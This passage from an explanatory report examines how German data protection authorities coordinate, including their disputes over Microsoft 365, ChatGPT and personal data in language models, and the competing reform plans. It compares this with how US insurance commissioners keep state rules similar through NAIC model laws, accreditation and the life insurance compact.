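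LDI NRW later played down the disagreement. It said most authorities had thought from the start that customers could not show they were complying unless Microsoft disclosed which of their data it used for its own purposes. Others thought the problem could be solved and wanted to try that first. Baden-Württemberg's commissioner tried hardest, but found that unexplained data transfers to Microsoft remained and eventually advised against the software too. In November 2022 the DSK unanimously adopted a critical finding on the product, by then called Microsoft 365.

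This account is plausible, but it comes from an authority that was defending the DSK before a parliament. Even if the authorities agreed on the legal principle, two years of mixed signals about a standard product were a burden for the companies concerned. The dispute continued after the majority's vote in 2020, and the authorities agreed only after the dissenters' own attempt at a solution had failed.

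The unanimity did not last either. In November 2025, after its own talks with Microsoft, Hesse's authority announced that organisations could now use Microsoft 365 lawfully under certain conditions, arguing that the company had changed its terms and practices since 2022. The authority may well be right, but its announcement again left customers elsewhere to ask whether their own commissioner agreed.

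### ChatGPT and personal data in language models

AI was a different test for the DSK because the authorities had to form a view while the technology was spreading. When ChatGPT became popular, its developer, OpenAI, had no establishment in the EU, so the rule on main establishments did not apply. Each Land authority was therefore responsible for the people in its own territory.

The DSK's task force on AI drew up a common list of questions about ChatGPT, which several Land authorities, including those of Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein, sent to OpenAI in April 2023. The authorities asked where the training data came from, what legal basis the company had for using them, how it protected children, and how people could exercise their rights. OpenAI did not have to answer a different questionnaire from each Land, but each authority could still judge the answers for itself.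 In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over the service in Europe, and Ireland's authority became the lead authority for it. The German inquiry seems to have ended without a published decision on whether ChatGPT was lawful.

In May 2024 the DSK published joint guidance for organisations choosing and using AI applications. It advised them to define the purpose first, check the legal basis, prefer closed systems that do not pass inputs on to others, and leave decisions with legal effects to people. In 2025 the DSK published further guidance on technical safeguards for developing and running AI systems, and on systems that look up documents before they answer.

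The DSK had more difficulty with the basic question of whether a language model itself contains personal data. If it does, storing the model counts as processing personal data, and a person may be able to demand that the developer delete information from it. If it does not, the GDPR covers the training data, the users' inputs and the model's outputs, but not the stored model.

Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that large language models do not contain personal data. Training splits text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and records statistical relationships between them as numbers. In the authority's view, these numbers are not information about an identifiable person, even if a model can later produce someone's name. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that a company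 using a model is not acting unlawfully merely because the developer broke the law in training it.

Other authorities took a different view. Baden-Württemberg's authority had already considered, in a November 2023 paper, that a model might contain personal data, since some attacks can recover training data from it. Seven weeks after Hamburg's paper, LDI NRW told its parliament that personal data could not be deleted from a model once it had entered through training, and treated this as an unsolved conflict with people's rights under the GDPR. On Hamburg's view there would be no conflict, because those rights do not apply to the model. The DSK, meanwhile, was still discussing a task force paper on when developers may use personal data for training.

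In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said in an opinion requested by Ireland's authority that authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must have only an insignificant likelihood that someone can extract personal data from it or that queries will produce such data, whether or not the user intends it. Some models may pass this test, so Hamburg's conclusion can still hold for them, but the authority can no longer presume that it holds for all models. The opinion also says that a company deploying a model that contains personal data should check whether the developer obtained the data unlawfully.

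The DSK's rules did not prevent this episode because they cover dissent from a common position but don't stop a member from publishing its own view before one exists. In a fast-moving field, companies most want advice during that early period. Hamburg did label its paper a contribution to discussion, and the open argument may have improved the board's opinion. But for about five months, a company's view of its duties could depend on which authority's paper its lawyers had read.

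### How inconsistent are the authorities?

Martini and Botta's evidence is a set of cases, such as the dispute over works councils, in which authorities interpreted the same provision differently. Because they are arguing for legal reform, they chose cases that illustrate a problem, and these do not show how often it occurs.

Industry surveys cover more companies, but they measure dissatisfaction with supervision. Bitkom (2025), the trade association of Germany's digital industry, reports that 69% of companies wanted a partial reform of data protection supervision, 21% wanted a fundamental one and 7% preferred the status quo. Its position paper gives neither the number of companies surveyed nor the wording of the questions. Companies can be dissatisfied for many reasons, including slow replies or dislike of the law itself, so the figures do not show how many had received an answer that another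 authority would have contradicted.

Better coordination between the authorities had the support of 74% of companies, mutual recognition of decisions 72%, a central database of decisions 70% and stronger centralisation 67%. Most companies apparently wanted consistent answers and would have accepted several ways of getting them. Bitkom also says that many companies find their Land authority practical and knowledgeable about their industry.

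The Land authorities call inconsistency a myth and cite the courts' record as evidence. Germany's Federal Administrative Court has issued few rulings on their decisions, which they say shows how uniform their practice is. They also report that the EU's Court of Justice mostly interpreted the law more strictly than they had in the few German cases it has heard.

Neither point shows much about consistency. A case reaches the highest court only if somebody has the money and patience to pursue it through the lower ones. If Bavaria permits a practice that Hamburg forbids, a Bavarian company has no reason to sue, and a Hamburg company may find it cheaper to comply. The EU rulings do answer a different complaint, that German authorities are too strict.

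LDI NRW gives a better defence by explaining why decisions differ. A company that relies on its "legitimate interest" in using data, for example, must show that the interest is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The answers depend on the industry and even on the software's settings, so two decisions may look contradictory although the authorities applied the same standard to different facts. Courts have also disagreed for years about people's right to see their data. LDI NRW concedes that some variation in small matters is unavoidable with so many companies to supervise.

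Nobody can currently say how much of the variation comes from the facts and how much from the authorities. *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* acknowledges that the authorities do not systematically collect and publish their decisions. Researchers would need such a collection to compare similar cases, and commissioners would need it to check how their colleagues had decided. Even the DSK's own papers were not all consistent. Several were not yet aligned with one another, according to a legal opinion that Saxony-Anhalt reported on at the meeting in January 2026.

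On the available evidence, the authorities do diverge, most clearly on questions the law leaves open or technology that has just come into use. HBDI overlooked Hamburg's paper, published a month earlier, when it claimed in 2024 that the Microsoft dispute was the last significant divergence. But the evidence also does not support Bitkom's picture of widespread contradictory demands. The lack of a permanent office probably makes agreement harder, since a new team has to learn the chair's work every year.

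### Has any Land attracted companies with lenient enforcement?

The closest thing to a documented case of "authority-hopping", or looking for the regulator most likely to approve, involves Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau. Schufa planned a service called "CheckNow" that would analyse people's bank statements, and presented it first to Bavaria's authority and then to Hesse's. Data protection and consumer advocates accused it of authority-hopping. Martini and Botta cite the accusation as an example of how differing interpretations give companies an incentive to shop around. The accusation is not evidence that Hesse offered leniency, and Schufa's head office was in Hesse, which may explain why it went there.

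Hesse's handling of Schufa is also evidence that an authority can be too lenient towards a company in its territory. Two of the EU rulings that the Land authorities cite in their own defence concern Schufa, one about its credit scores and the other about how long it could store records of people's discharge from debt. Both cases began with complaints that Hesse's authority had rejected, and the court took a stricter view than the authority did. From outside, though, an honest misreading of an unclear law would look the same as leniency.

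There seems to be no known case of a company moving its main establishment to another Land to get a milder data protection authority. Companies have little incentive to do so because the GDPR and its maximum fines are the same everywhere in Germany, so a move could gain only a different interpretation or a slower regulator. To change its authority, a company would have to move its head office or the place where it makes decisions about data. Commissioners also have little incentive to attract companies, since they are independent and gain nothing from the taxes and jobs a new company brings.

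A Land parliament gains when companies locate in the Land, and it sets the data protection authority's budget. It could make the Land more attractive to companies by leaving the authority short of staff, without changing the law. The GDPR requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, but that standard is vague. A shortage of staff would also affect people outside the Land, because the authority at a company's main establishment supervises how the company treats customers throughout Germany. Brandenburg's commissioner lacked the staff to pursue the dispute over Tesla's cameras, but nothing suggests that the Land had kept the office small to win the factory.

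## Why does Germany's federal government want to take over the supervision of business?

The federal government argues that supervision by separate Land authorities burdens business and holds back innovation. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet approved key points for a reform that would give the BfDI almost all supervision of companies. Knauth (2026), in *Datenschutz für Unternehmen*, reports that the government's reasons are differing interpretations of the law, uneven enforcement and the effort of coordinating so many offices. The Land governments prefer a bill that the Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which they vote, adopted in July. It would leave supervision with the Land authorities but oblige them to follow joint decisions.

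Each side cites earlier agreements in support of its plan. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the federal governing parties promised to concentrate supervision "in the interests of business" and to give the DSK a statutory basis. That December, the federal government and the Länder agreed to complete a reform by the end of 2027. Their agenda listed more power for the BfDI, a stronger DSK and lead authorities among the Länder as possible parts of the reform, so each side could later claim to be carrying out the agenda.

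The Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026) presents the plan as a way to unify data protection law and reduce the burden on companies. Most businesses are already subject to the same law nationwide, so in practice the plan could unify only how that law is interpreted and enforced.

The government also wants the BfDI to help make the use of data possible, and the office's name would include "data use". In July the coalition's leaders had gone further and agreed to press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR. The exemption would cover 99% of German companies, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. The cabinet left this idea out of its key points.

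### How the Bundesrat would bind the authorities

The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026) would write the DSK into federal law. Each Land and the federation would keep one vote, and members could no longer opt out of a decision simply by declaring their dissent. The Bundesrat intends these decisions for questions of general importance, such as how to interpret a provision of the GDPR or assess a new technology. If the authorities could not agree on Germany's position in the European Data Protection Board, a simple majority would decide it.

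The members would set their own voting rules for other decisions. They could require a large majority on the questions that divide them most, which could leave those questions unanswered.

Under the Bundesrat's bill, a DSK decision would bind only the DSK's members. Richter and Spiecker gen. Döhmann (2022), in *Rechtliche Möglichkeiten zur Stärkung und Institutionalisierung der Kooperation der Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden*, give the example of an authority that reprimands a company for telling people too little about what it does with their data, although the company gave every detail the DSK had decided was sufficient. At present the company cannot rely on the DSK's decision in court. Under the bill, the authority would be breaking a duty to its fellow members, but the company would still have no enforceable right. The Bundesrat expects binding decisions to affect companies' legal position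 indirectly and leaves the details to general administrative law. The bill contains no penalty for a commissioner who ignores a vote.

### Three companies and one AI system

The bill's other two tools, a lead authority and binding assessments, apply to individual cases. Suppose a corporate group consists of a manufacturer in Bavaria with €800 million in annual sales, a logistics firm in Hesse with €300 million and a retailer in Hamburg with €100 million. All three start using the same AI system to sort job applications. The current rule on main establishments covers one company with several sites, but these are three companies, each responsible for its own applicants' data, so three authorities may examine the same software.

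Under the bill, the group could ask for a single authority:

1. The companies apply jointly to any one of the three authorities and name the other two. They choose Hamburg's, which must inform its colleagues without delay.
2. Bavaria's authority for business becomes responsible, because the company with the highest sales in Germany has its seat there. Its responsibility begins when it formally confirms it.
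3. Bavaria's authority has one month from the arrival of the complete application. If the last document arrives on 1 March, the deadline is 1 April.
4. If Bavaria's authority misses the deadline, the law treats the authority that the companies applied for as responsible.

In the last case, Hamburg's authority could end up supervising the group's shared data processing although Bavaria has the largest company. "Applied for" could mean the authority the companies want or the one that received their application, but the companies choose it either way. They also choose whether to apply at all, so a group that gets on well with all three authorities can keep them.

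Suppose Bavaria's authority examines the system and finds it lawful as long as a person reviews every rejection. A year later, an unrelated company in Saxony buys the same system. Under the bill's version of the "one for all" principle, Saxony's authority would have to accept the Bavarian assessment if the company uses the system without substantial changes. If the company adds an analysis of video interviews or lets the software reject people by itself, the assessment would no longer bind Saxony's authority.

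The bill does not define a substantial change, and for AI that definition could determine whether the rule is useful. Suppliers often replace the model inside a product, and an update that leaves the screen unchanged may alter which applicants rank highest. If every new model ended the binding effect, authorities would soon repeat each other's work, but if no update did, they would rely on an examination of software that nobody uses any more.

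Binding assessments would also make authority-hopping more rewarding. At present, a lenient assessment helps a company with only one authority. Under the bill it would count throughout Germany, so a supplier would have reason to look for its first customer in the Land where it expected the most lenient assessment. The Bundesrat wants the DSK's rules to include common testing standards, which would reduce this risk if the DSK's members could agree on strict ones.

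### What the cabinet would leave to the Länder

The cabinet's two pages of key points are not yet a bill. According to *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026), they would centralise the supervision of business at the BfDI "as completely as possible". The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, would choose a president for the enlarged authority, and the Bundesrat would choose a vice-president. An advisory council would represent business, employees, researchers and civil society but have no part in daily operations.

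The Länder would keep the supervision of their own public bodies and of private, non-commercial activity such as clubs. The DSK would be written into law and receive a permanent office at the BfDI. The Land authorities had asked for both changes so that they could coordinate their supervision of business, but they would lose most of that supervision. Cornelißen does not list binding votes among the changes. The DSK would still be useful for coordinating the supervision of public bodies, since schools and town halls in the sixteen Länder often buy the same software.

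The word "commercial" is likely to cause disputes, so the eventual bill will need to define it more clearly. Cornelißen gives the example of a club that also runs a business. German trade law also does not treat doctors, lawyers and other liberal professions as commercial, so on a strict reading a law firm might stay with its Land authority while a café in the same building moved to the BfDI.

### The constitutional ban on mixed administration

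Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, assigns administrative tasks either to the federation or to the states (Länder). The Federal Constitutional Court has concluded that the two may not simply carry out a task together, because people must be able to tell which government is accountable. For this reason, it ruled in 2007 against job centres that the federal employment agency ran jointly with local authorities.

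The federal government has long used this ban as an argument against binding DSK votes. In 2021 the interior ministry thought that even giving the DSK a legal foundation would require amending the Basic Law. A later government bill, which lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, would have mentioned the DSK in statute but deliberately left its decisions without legal force. In its August 2026 reply to the Bundesrat, the government again raised the ban, along with the independence that EU law guarantees to data protection authorities, and called the Bundesrat's proposals at least partly problematic.

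Herbst (2026) rejects this argument in *Stellungnahme zur Vorlage 18/4897*, a legal opinion for North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament. The Constitutional Court allows exceptions where there is a special reason for cooperation and the field is narrow. Herbst argues that the independence of data protection authorities is such a reason. No minister may order them to interpret the law alike, so they need another way to reach consistent decisions. He also considers data protection a narrow field. The votes could bind only the authorities, and each would still issue its own orders, so a company would know whom to sue.

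Richter and Spiecker gen. Döhmann had reached the same conclusion in 2022, though a working group on strengthening the DSK commissioned their opinion. The Bundesrat's limit on the effect of votes closely matches these opinions.

Herbst's point about independence is persuasive. It is less obvious that the field is narrow, since it covers the customer and staff records of almost every company, although the authorities would share only the interpretation of the law, not its enforcement. Herbst also reports that no member used the opt-out in the 2022 clause during its first three years, so votes have been closer to binding in practice than the dispute suggests.

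The "one for all" principle seems more vulnerable than majority voting. If the BfDI, a federal authority, assessed a system used by a telecommunications company, its assessment would bind sixteen Länder that had no vote. The lack of a vote is also a problem for the authorities' independence. Martini and Botta defend binding votes partly because every authority takes part in them, but Saxony's authority would have had no part in Bavaria's assessment of the recruitment software.

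### Can the federation act without the Länder's consent?

The Länder normally carry out federal laws, but Article 87(3) of the Basic Law lets the federation create an independent federal authority for any matter on which it may legislate. The government relies mainly on the federation's power to legislate on economic and labour law, and concludes that it does not need the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundesrat could then only object, and the Bundestag could override the objection.

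Herbst agrees that the federation could have given the BfDI the supervision of business long ago but chose to leave it to the Länder. He thinks taking it over now would breach the unwritten duty of loyalty between federation and Länder only if the federation abused its power, and he sees good reasons for reform.

The Land authorities call the cabinet's plan legally untenable. In their Stuttgart proposals of June 2026, they had argued that the Länder are in principle responsible for making and enforcing laws on medical care, research, schools, culture and the media. This is a good argument against a complete takeover, but it hardly prevents the BfDI from supervising a car manufacturer. Herbst sees similar gaps in federal power. If a drug company runs a clinical study with a university hospital that belongs to a Land, the study could still involve two authorities after the reform, even though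 partners most need a common answer in such joint projects.

The government would allow the BfDI to open dependent branch offices if companies turn out to need contacts nearby. Herbst warns that such branches might in substance be lower federal authorities, which require an urgent need, a majority of all members of the Bundestag and the Bundesrat's consent. The safest way to avoid needing that consent is therefore to run everything from Bonn. But Herbst expects that small local firms would find a large central authority harder to reach and that their supervision might become slower and less effective. He would transfer the supervision of only some companies, such as foreign companies and large ones with sites in several Länder.

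Making votes in the DSK binding, by contrast, would need the Bundesrat's consent. Federal law would prescribe how Land authorities work, and Herbst advises using a form of legislation from which no Land can depart. The Bundesrat would presumably agree, since it proposed the idea. The obstacle is the Bundestag, where the coalition that wants centralisation has a majority.

### What the Land authorities would give up

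The Land authorities themselves propose some centralisation. The Stuttgart paper, which they adopted unanimously three weeks before the Bundesrat's vote, supports the bill and adds to it. The authorities would make the BfDI responsible for companies that serve people in Germany but have no establishment in the EU. If that rule had applied in 2023, the BfDI could have questioned OpenAI about ChatGPT on behalf of the whole country.

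The BfDI would also advise providers of services that serve as infrastructure for users across Germany, which might well include office software such as Microsoft 365. The Land authorities would still make decisions about the companies they supervise. A shared website would take all enquiries, whichever authority was responsible, and a common database would show each authority's decisions.

The Land authorities oppose a wider transfer because they spend much of their time on small firms and individual complaints. In 2025 they held hundreds of events and gave thousands of consultations, which mainly helped the small and medium-sized companies and self-employed people that make up 99.2% of German businesses. They also point out that a transfer would not reduce the number of complaints, and someone would still have to read each one and ask the company to respond.

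This is a strong reply to the promise of efficiency. A company with sites in several Länder already has one authority, so the BfDI could reduce duplicate work mainly where separate companies use the same system or belong to the same group. The reply is weaker against the promise of consistency, because one authority can give its staff a single interpretation, while eighteen have to negotiate one. After the cabinet's decision, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026) again recommended the Stuttgart proposals and the Bundesrat's bill as the effective way to reform.

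### How many people would the BfDI need?

Estimates of how many extra staff the BfDI would need differ by hundreds of posts. According to Dachwitz, the Land authorities said it would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, then federal commissioner, expected the increase to be somewhere between the high double digits and the low hundreds. The cabinet gave no figure and made the whole plan subject to funding. It expects savings in the Länder to offset some of the cost.

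Federal and Land authorities received well over 60,000 complaints in 2025, more than half of them about private organisations. If the BfDI took on 30,000 extra complaints, each new employee would handle about 64 a year with 470 extra staff, or 300 with 100 extra staff. The calculation is crude, because the BfDI already handles some of these complaints, existing staff could help and employees have other work. Even so, the lower staffing estimate seems to depend on standard procedures saving a lot of work, or on staff giving each case much less attention.

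Both estimates came from offices with a stake in the result. The Land authorities can use a high figure to argue that centralisation is expensive, while the BfDI would find it easier to gain the new powers if the figure were low. Dachwitz warns that too few staff would inevitably weaken supervision, and notes that the authorities already have little time for inspections unless they receive a complaint.

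Supervision could also weaken before the transfer. Baden-Württemberg plans to cut 40% of its data protection authority's posts, according to *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen* (Scheibchen, 2026), published a week before the cabinet's decision. The Land's commissioner, Tobias Keber, says the cut would violate EU rules. A spokesperson for the BfDI considers a transfer feasible from 2028. If other Länder cut posts early and the BfDI hires late, companies and complainants could for a time find too few staff at either level who know their cases. The Land authorities also fear legal uncertainty during the transfer, because the key points contain no transition plan.

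### What industry supports

Industry wants reform, but its figures do not show equal support for a federal takeover. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the plan in *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht*, a press release from the day of the cabinet's decision, and reported that 93% of companies considered a reform necessary. A company that wants reform could still prefer binding votes to a federal takeover. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, better coordination had slightly more support than stronger centralisation.

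The industry federation BDI (2026) likewise welcomed a reform in January, before either plan existed. It complained of inconsistent assessments and said that companies active in several regions were especially dissatisfied. Those companies would gain most from a single federal authority, because a bakery with one shop already deals with a single office, and one closer than a federal authority in Bonn.

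The new federal commissioner, Moritz Hennemann, has also praised plans for data protection reform, as Dachwitz reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (2026). Hennemann has an institutional interest in the plans too, because the authority he heads would grow.

### Who supervises AI?

Companies that use AI on personal data have to satisfy two sets of supervisors. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, coordinates market surveillance under the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems. According to Cornelißen, the BfDI and the Land authorities are responsible for data protection and biometrics.

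In the recruitment software example, Bavaria's authority would examine what the companies do with applicants' data. A separate market surveillance authority would check whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The "one for all" principle covers only data protection assessments, so even a favourable assessment would not bind the Network Agency.

The cabinet's key points do not mention AI, but they would move the data protection side of this work to the BfDI wherever a company is involved. The three companies in the example would then deal with one federal authority about their applicants' data instead of three Land authorities. They would still deal with the market surveillance authorities about the software.

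## How have US insurance commissioners kept 50 sets of rules similar?

US insurance commissioners have kept their rules most similar where a state would lose something by differing. The NAIC drafts model laws on many subjects, but states adopt them most reliably when accreditation requires it or a federal deadline is approaching. Rules on solvency, an insurer's ability to pay its claims, have therefore become more uniform than rules on how insurers treat their customers.

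### Why Congress matters to state commissioners

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce, so Congress could not regulate insurance under its power over interstate commerce. An insurer that sold policies in many states had to meet each state's rules. The commissioners founded the NAIC two years later. No federal regulator competed with them at the time, so a state risked little by ignoring the association.

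That changed in 1944, when the Court decided in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, a price-fixing case, that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce. A year later, the McCarran-Ferguson Act gave control back to the states. Under the Act, federal laws do not override state insurance law unless they specifically concern insurance. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so Congress can amend or repeal it if it becomes dissatisfied with state regulation.

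The states also have money at stake. In 2004 Congress was considering the draft SMART Act, which aimed to make state insurance regulation more uniform. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that many regulators and legislators believed the act threatened the estimated $12 billion a year that states collected in premium taxes. Commissioners still argue for common rules as a way of keeping their powers. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, did so in August 2026 when he called for an NAIC model law on AI (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026).

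### From a draft to a state law

A model law passes through several stages before it binds an insurer:

1. A group of commissioners asks its parent committee for permission to draft. AgentSync, a company that sells licensing software, describes two tests that have applied since 2007. The subject must need a national minimum standard or uniform rules, and the members must commit resources to getting the law adopted.
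2. State officials and NAIC staff draft the text and take public comments.
3. The commissioners vote on the text as a body.
4. Each state decides whether to enact it, change it or ignore it. This is usually a matter for the legislature, though a regulator can adopt a model regulation if state law already gives it the power.

GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity and Uniformity* (2009), a report by the audit agency of Congress, found that drafting a model law often takes months or years because so many participants have different priorities. But most of the variation arises in the last stage, when states decide whether to adopt the model. Le Moyne College's *Faculty Research Spotlight* (2021) notes that the NAIC has developed 215 model laws, some of which hardly any state has adopted.

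One of the least successful model laws concerned market conduct, meaning how insurers sell policies and deal with customers. The NAIC and an association of state legislators wrote it in 2004, partly to prove to Congress that the SMART Act was unnecessary. By March 2009, only one state had passed it. NAIC officials told GAO that the law would have restricted states' ability to regulate their own markets. The commissioners had voted for a common rule under pressure from Congress, but most states did not want to be bound by it. Congress never passed the SMART Act, so states faced no consequences for not adopting the model.

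### How accreditation works

Accreditation gives states a reason to adopt common standards. Several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s, and a congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988. The commissioners started work on common standards that September and adopted a formal certification programme in June 1990, according to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026).

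The standards cover a state's laws, its supervision of insurers' finances, its staff, and its procedures for licensing companies or approving a change of owner. A state's law need not copy the NAIC's text. On capital requirements, for example, a "substantially similar" law is enough. The review itself works as follows:

1. The state completes a self-evaluation, and the NAIC's lawyers check its laws against the standards.
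2. A team of about three to eight experts, whom the NAIC pays by the hour, spends three to five days at the department. The team reads the files on selected insurers, interviews staff and discusses its findings with the state.
3. The team recommends a decision to a committee of commissioners.
4. The committee questions the state's representatives, sends them out and decides. It can put an accredited state on probation, suspend its accreditation or revoke it. The state can appeal against a suspension or revocation, but not against probation.

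Accreditation lasts five years, with a smaller review each year. It helps insurers mainly by sparing them repeated examinations. Suppose an insurer has its legal home in Iowa and holds licences in 30 other states. Each of those states must examine the insurer's finances periodically, but it may accept Iowa's report instead if Iowa's department was accredited at the time of the examination. If Iowa lost its accreditation, the insurer could face separate examinations by the other 30 states.

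Under the 2019 version of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model law, a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can qualify to do business without setting aside collateral for its customers if it is based in an accredited state. It could lose that benefit if its home state lost accreditation.

The home state's insurers therefore have a reason to ask their legislature for laws they might otherwise oppose. An insurer that dislikes a new audit requirement may still prefer it to 30 extra examinations. This reverses the usual incentive in a race to the bottom, because a state that weakens its solvency laws becomes less attractive to insurers with customers in other states.

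All 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands now hold accreditation. That may mean the threat of losing accreditation makes them all comply, or that the commissioners are reluctant to fail one another. *Insurance Regulation* (Fogel), GAO testimony from the programme's early years, said accreditation had spread the NAIC's standards but did not yet convincingly show that accredited departments could regulate insurers effectively. GAO was more positive by 2002, when *State Insurance Regulation* (Hillman 2002) credited the programme with considerable progress towards uniform solvency oversight, which is a narrower claim than that the oversight was good.

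Adding a new standard normally takes four years or longer. Each proposal must include an explanation of how it relates to solvency, a cost estimate and the number of jurisdictions that have already adopted the law in question. After a year of public exposure, the committee and then the full membership must each approve it by a 60% vote. States then have at least two more years to legislate. The committee can start a faster process by a three-quarters vote.

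Insurers have also resisted additions to the NAIC's accreditation standards. In 2007 the NAIC proposed requiring two model laws, one on liquidating failed insurers and the other on audits, and some industry representatives objected that such laws did not belong in the programme, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Accreditation Process Under Debate* (2007). The standards now cover both subjects. The NAIC's *New or Revised Financial Solvency Regulation-Related Model Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists two more recent changes as acceptable but not required: 2021 revisions on failed insurers and 2023 revisions on guaranty associations, which pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

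### Do states adopt required laws faster?

Four model laws allow a rough comparison. The figures on group capital come from the NAIC's *Covered Agreement* (2025), those on collateral from JD Supra's *US-EU Covered Agreement*, and those on market conduct from GAO. The data security count is less reliable because it comes from CompassMSP, an IT company that sells compliance services.

| Model law or revision | Accreditation standard? | Adoption |
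|---|---|---|
| Calculation of an insurance group's capital (2020) | Yes, from January 2026 | 46 states by June 2025 |
| Lower collateral for foreign reinsurers (2011) | Yes, from January 2019 | About 35 states by 2017 |
| Data security (2017) | No | At least 28 jurisdictions by early 2026 |
| Market conduct oversight (2004) | No | One state by March 2009 |

More states adopted the laws needed for accreditation than other laws, even before the requirement took effect. ThinkAdvisor's *States Slow to Adopt NAIC Health Models* (2016) reported a similar difference between solvency laws and health insurance laws, although only 14 states had enacted the most popular recent model.

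Accreditation probably does not explain the whole gap. Commissioners choose laws that already have support as accreditation standards, so some of these laws might have spread anyway. Pressure from abroad also helped the group capital rule, because without it the EU could have imposed its own capital requirement on American insurance groups. And commissioners may have had more reason to support solvency laws, which give them new powers over insurers, than the market conduct model, which limited what they could do.

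### One filing system for every state

The NAIC also makes states more alike by doing work for them. Its 2026 budget provides for 576 staff, nearly half of them in information technology. Insurers send their quarterly and annual accounts to a central database, and regulators can generally see them within 24 hours. NAIC analysts grade the risk of securities that insurers own, which few states could afford to do alone. The NAIC's SERFF system lets insurers submit new policies and prices to state regulators electronically.

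A shared filing system standardises what companies submit, but regulators may still review it differently. GAO found in 2009 that SERFF, the states' shared electronic system for insurance filings, had simplified filing and reduced errors, but states still reviewed the contents differently and asked for different supporting documents.

States pay very little for these services. In its 2026 budget, the NAIC (2025) expected members to contribute $2.6 million, or about 1.5% of its operating revenue of $175.2 million. Annual contributions range from the minimum of $10,000, which Wyoming pays, to the maximum of $150,000, which California, Florida, New York and Texas each pay.

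Most of the rest comes from the companies the members regulate, or from firms that serve them. Insurers pay $51.6 million in fees to file their accounts. The fee is $30 per million dollars of premiums, up to $108,817 for one company or $544,085 for a group. Administrative services, mainly for a national registry of insurance agents, bring in $37.9 million, and fees for grading securities bring in another $36.3 million.

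### A compact for life insurance products

Life insurers wanted to go further and have one office approve new products for the whole country. Banks and securities firms, which compete with life insurers for people's savings, could already get approval from a single regulator.

The commissioners first tried a voluntary version, a pilot that ten states began in May 2001. Insurers could file a product once for review against common standards, but each state could add its own requirements and could still reject the product after its review. Insurers had submitted only two products by June 2002, according to Hillman. They told the NAIC that the states had kept too many exceptions, and the larger states generally had the most.

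The NAIC responded with an interstate compact, which began operating in 2006. Its members transfer part of their power to a joint commission, which writes standards for life insurance, annuities (which pay a regular income), disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. An insurer files its product with the commission and, if the commission approves it, can sell it in the participating states. The Insurance Compact charges insurers a basic fee of $1,500 for a product that needs an actuary's review and $750 for one that does not, and expects about $2.7 million in filing fees for 2026.

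By March 2009, 34 states had joined the compact, which solved the pilot's main problem for them. But it couldn't make the strictest large states accept a common standard. California and Florida had not joined because, according to industry officials, their own standards were stricter. Members still made some choices themselves, such as whether an insurer can cancel an old life policy after discovering that the customer lied.

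Car and home insurance are harder to include because a policy has to match the state's law on who pays for an accident and how much, and those laws differ. A life insurer usually pays when somebody dies, so its policies need less adjustment from one state to the next.

### A federal deadline that a majority could meet

Congress has twice set deadlines for states through conditional preemption, using conditions that worked differently. Under conditional preemption, federal law displaces state law only if states fail to meet a condition in time.

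Agents and brokers who sold insurance in several states had to meet each state's licensing rules. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave the states three years, until 12 November 2002, to adopt uniform rules or recognise each other's licences. *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB* (2017), a study by the brokers' association CIAB, explains that at least 29 of the 56 states and territories had to do so. Otherwise a new national body, NARAB, would take over licensing for agents who worked across state lines. State commissioners would have run NARAB, so they would still have had some control.

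The states chose mutual recognition as the quicker option. To qualify, a state had to license an out-of-state agent who sent in an application, a fee and proof of a valid licence at home. It also had to accept the home state's rules on further training, impose no extra conditions based on where the agent lived, and treat agents from all other qualifying states alike.

The NAIC wrote a model law in 2000. By June 2001, 35 legislatures had passed laws intended to meet the licensing reciprocity requirement, according to Insurance Journal's *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed* (2001). A year later, 46 states had enacted some version of the model. In August 2002 the NAIC certified 35 jurisdictions, six more than necessary. Congress had assigned the certification to the NAIC, which had an obvious interest in finding that enough of its members qualified.

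Only one state had adopted the market conduct model in five years without a deadline. Where there was a deadline, it required only a majority of states, and several of the largest stayed out. California fingerprinted agents from other states to find criminal records, and it refused to stop because it thought stopping would weaken consumer protection. PropertyCasualty360's *CIAB* (2002) reported the brokers' association's complaint that four of the largest states had not acted. In 2009 California, Florida, New York and Washington were the only states still without certification.

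California had a reasonable case. Only 17 states ran full fingerprint checks in 2009, so under mutual recognition the strict states were asked to trust the checks of more lenient ones. A uniform fingerprinting rule would have avoided the problem, but many legislatures had not given their regulators access to the necessary police records.

Although the states had met the condition, Congress passed another law to create NARAB in January 2015. This time membership was voluntary for agents, but NARAB's board remained unfilled for years.

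### A federal deadline for each state

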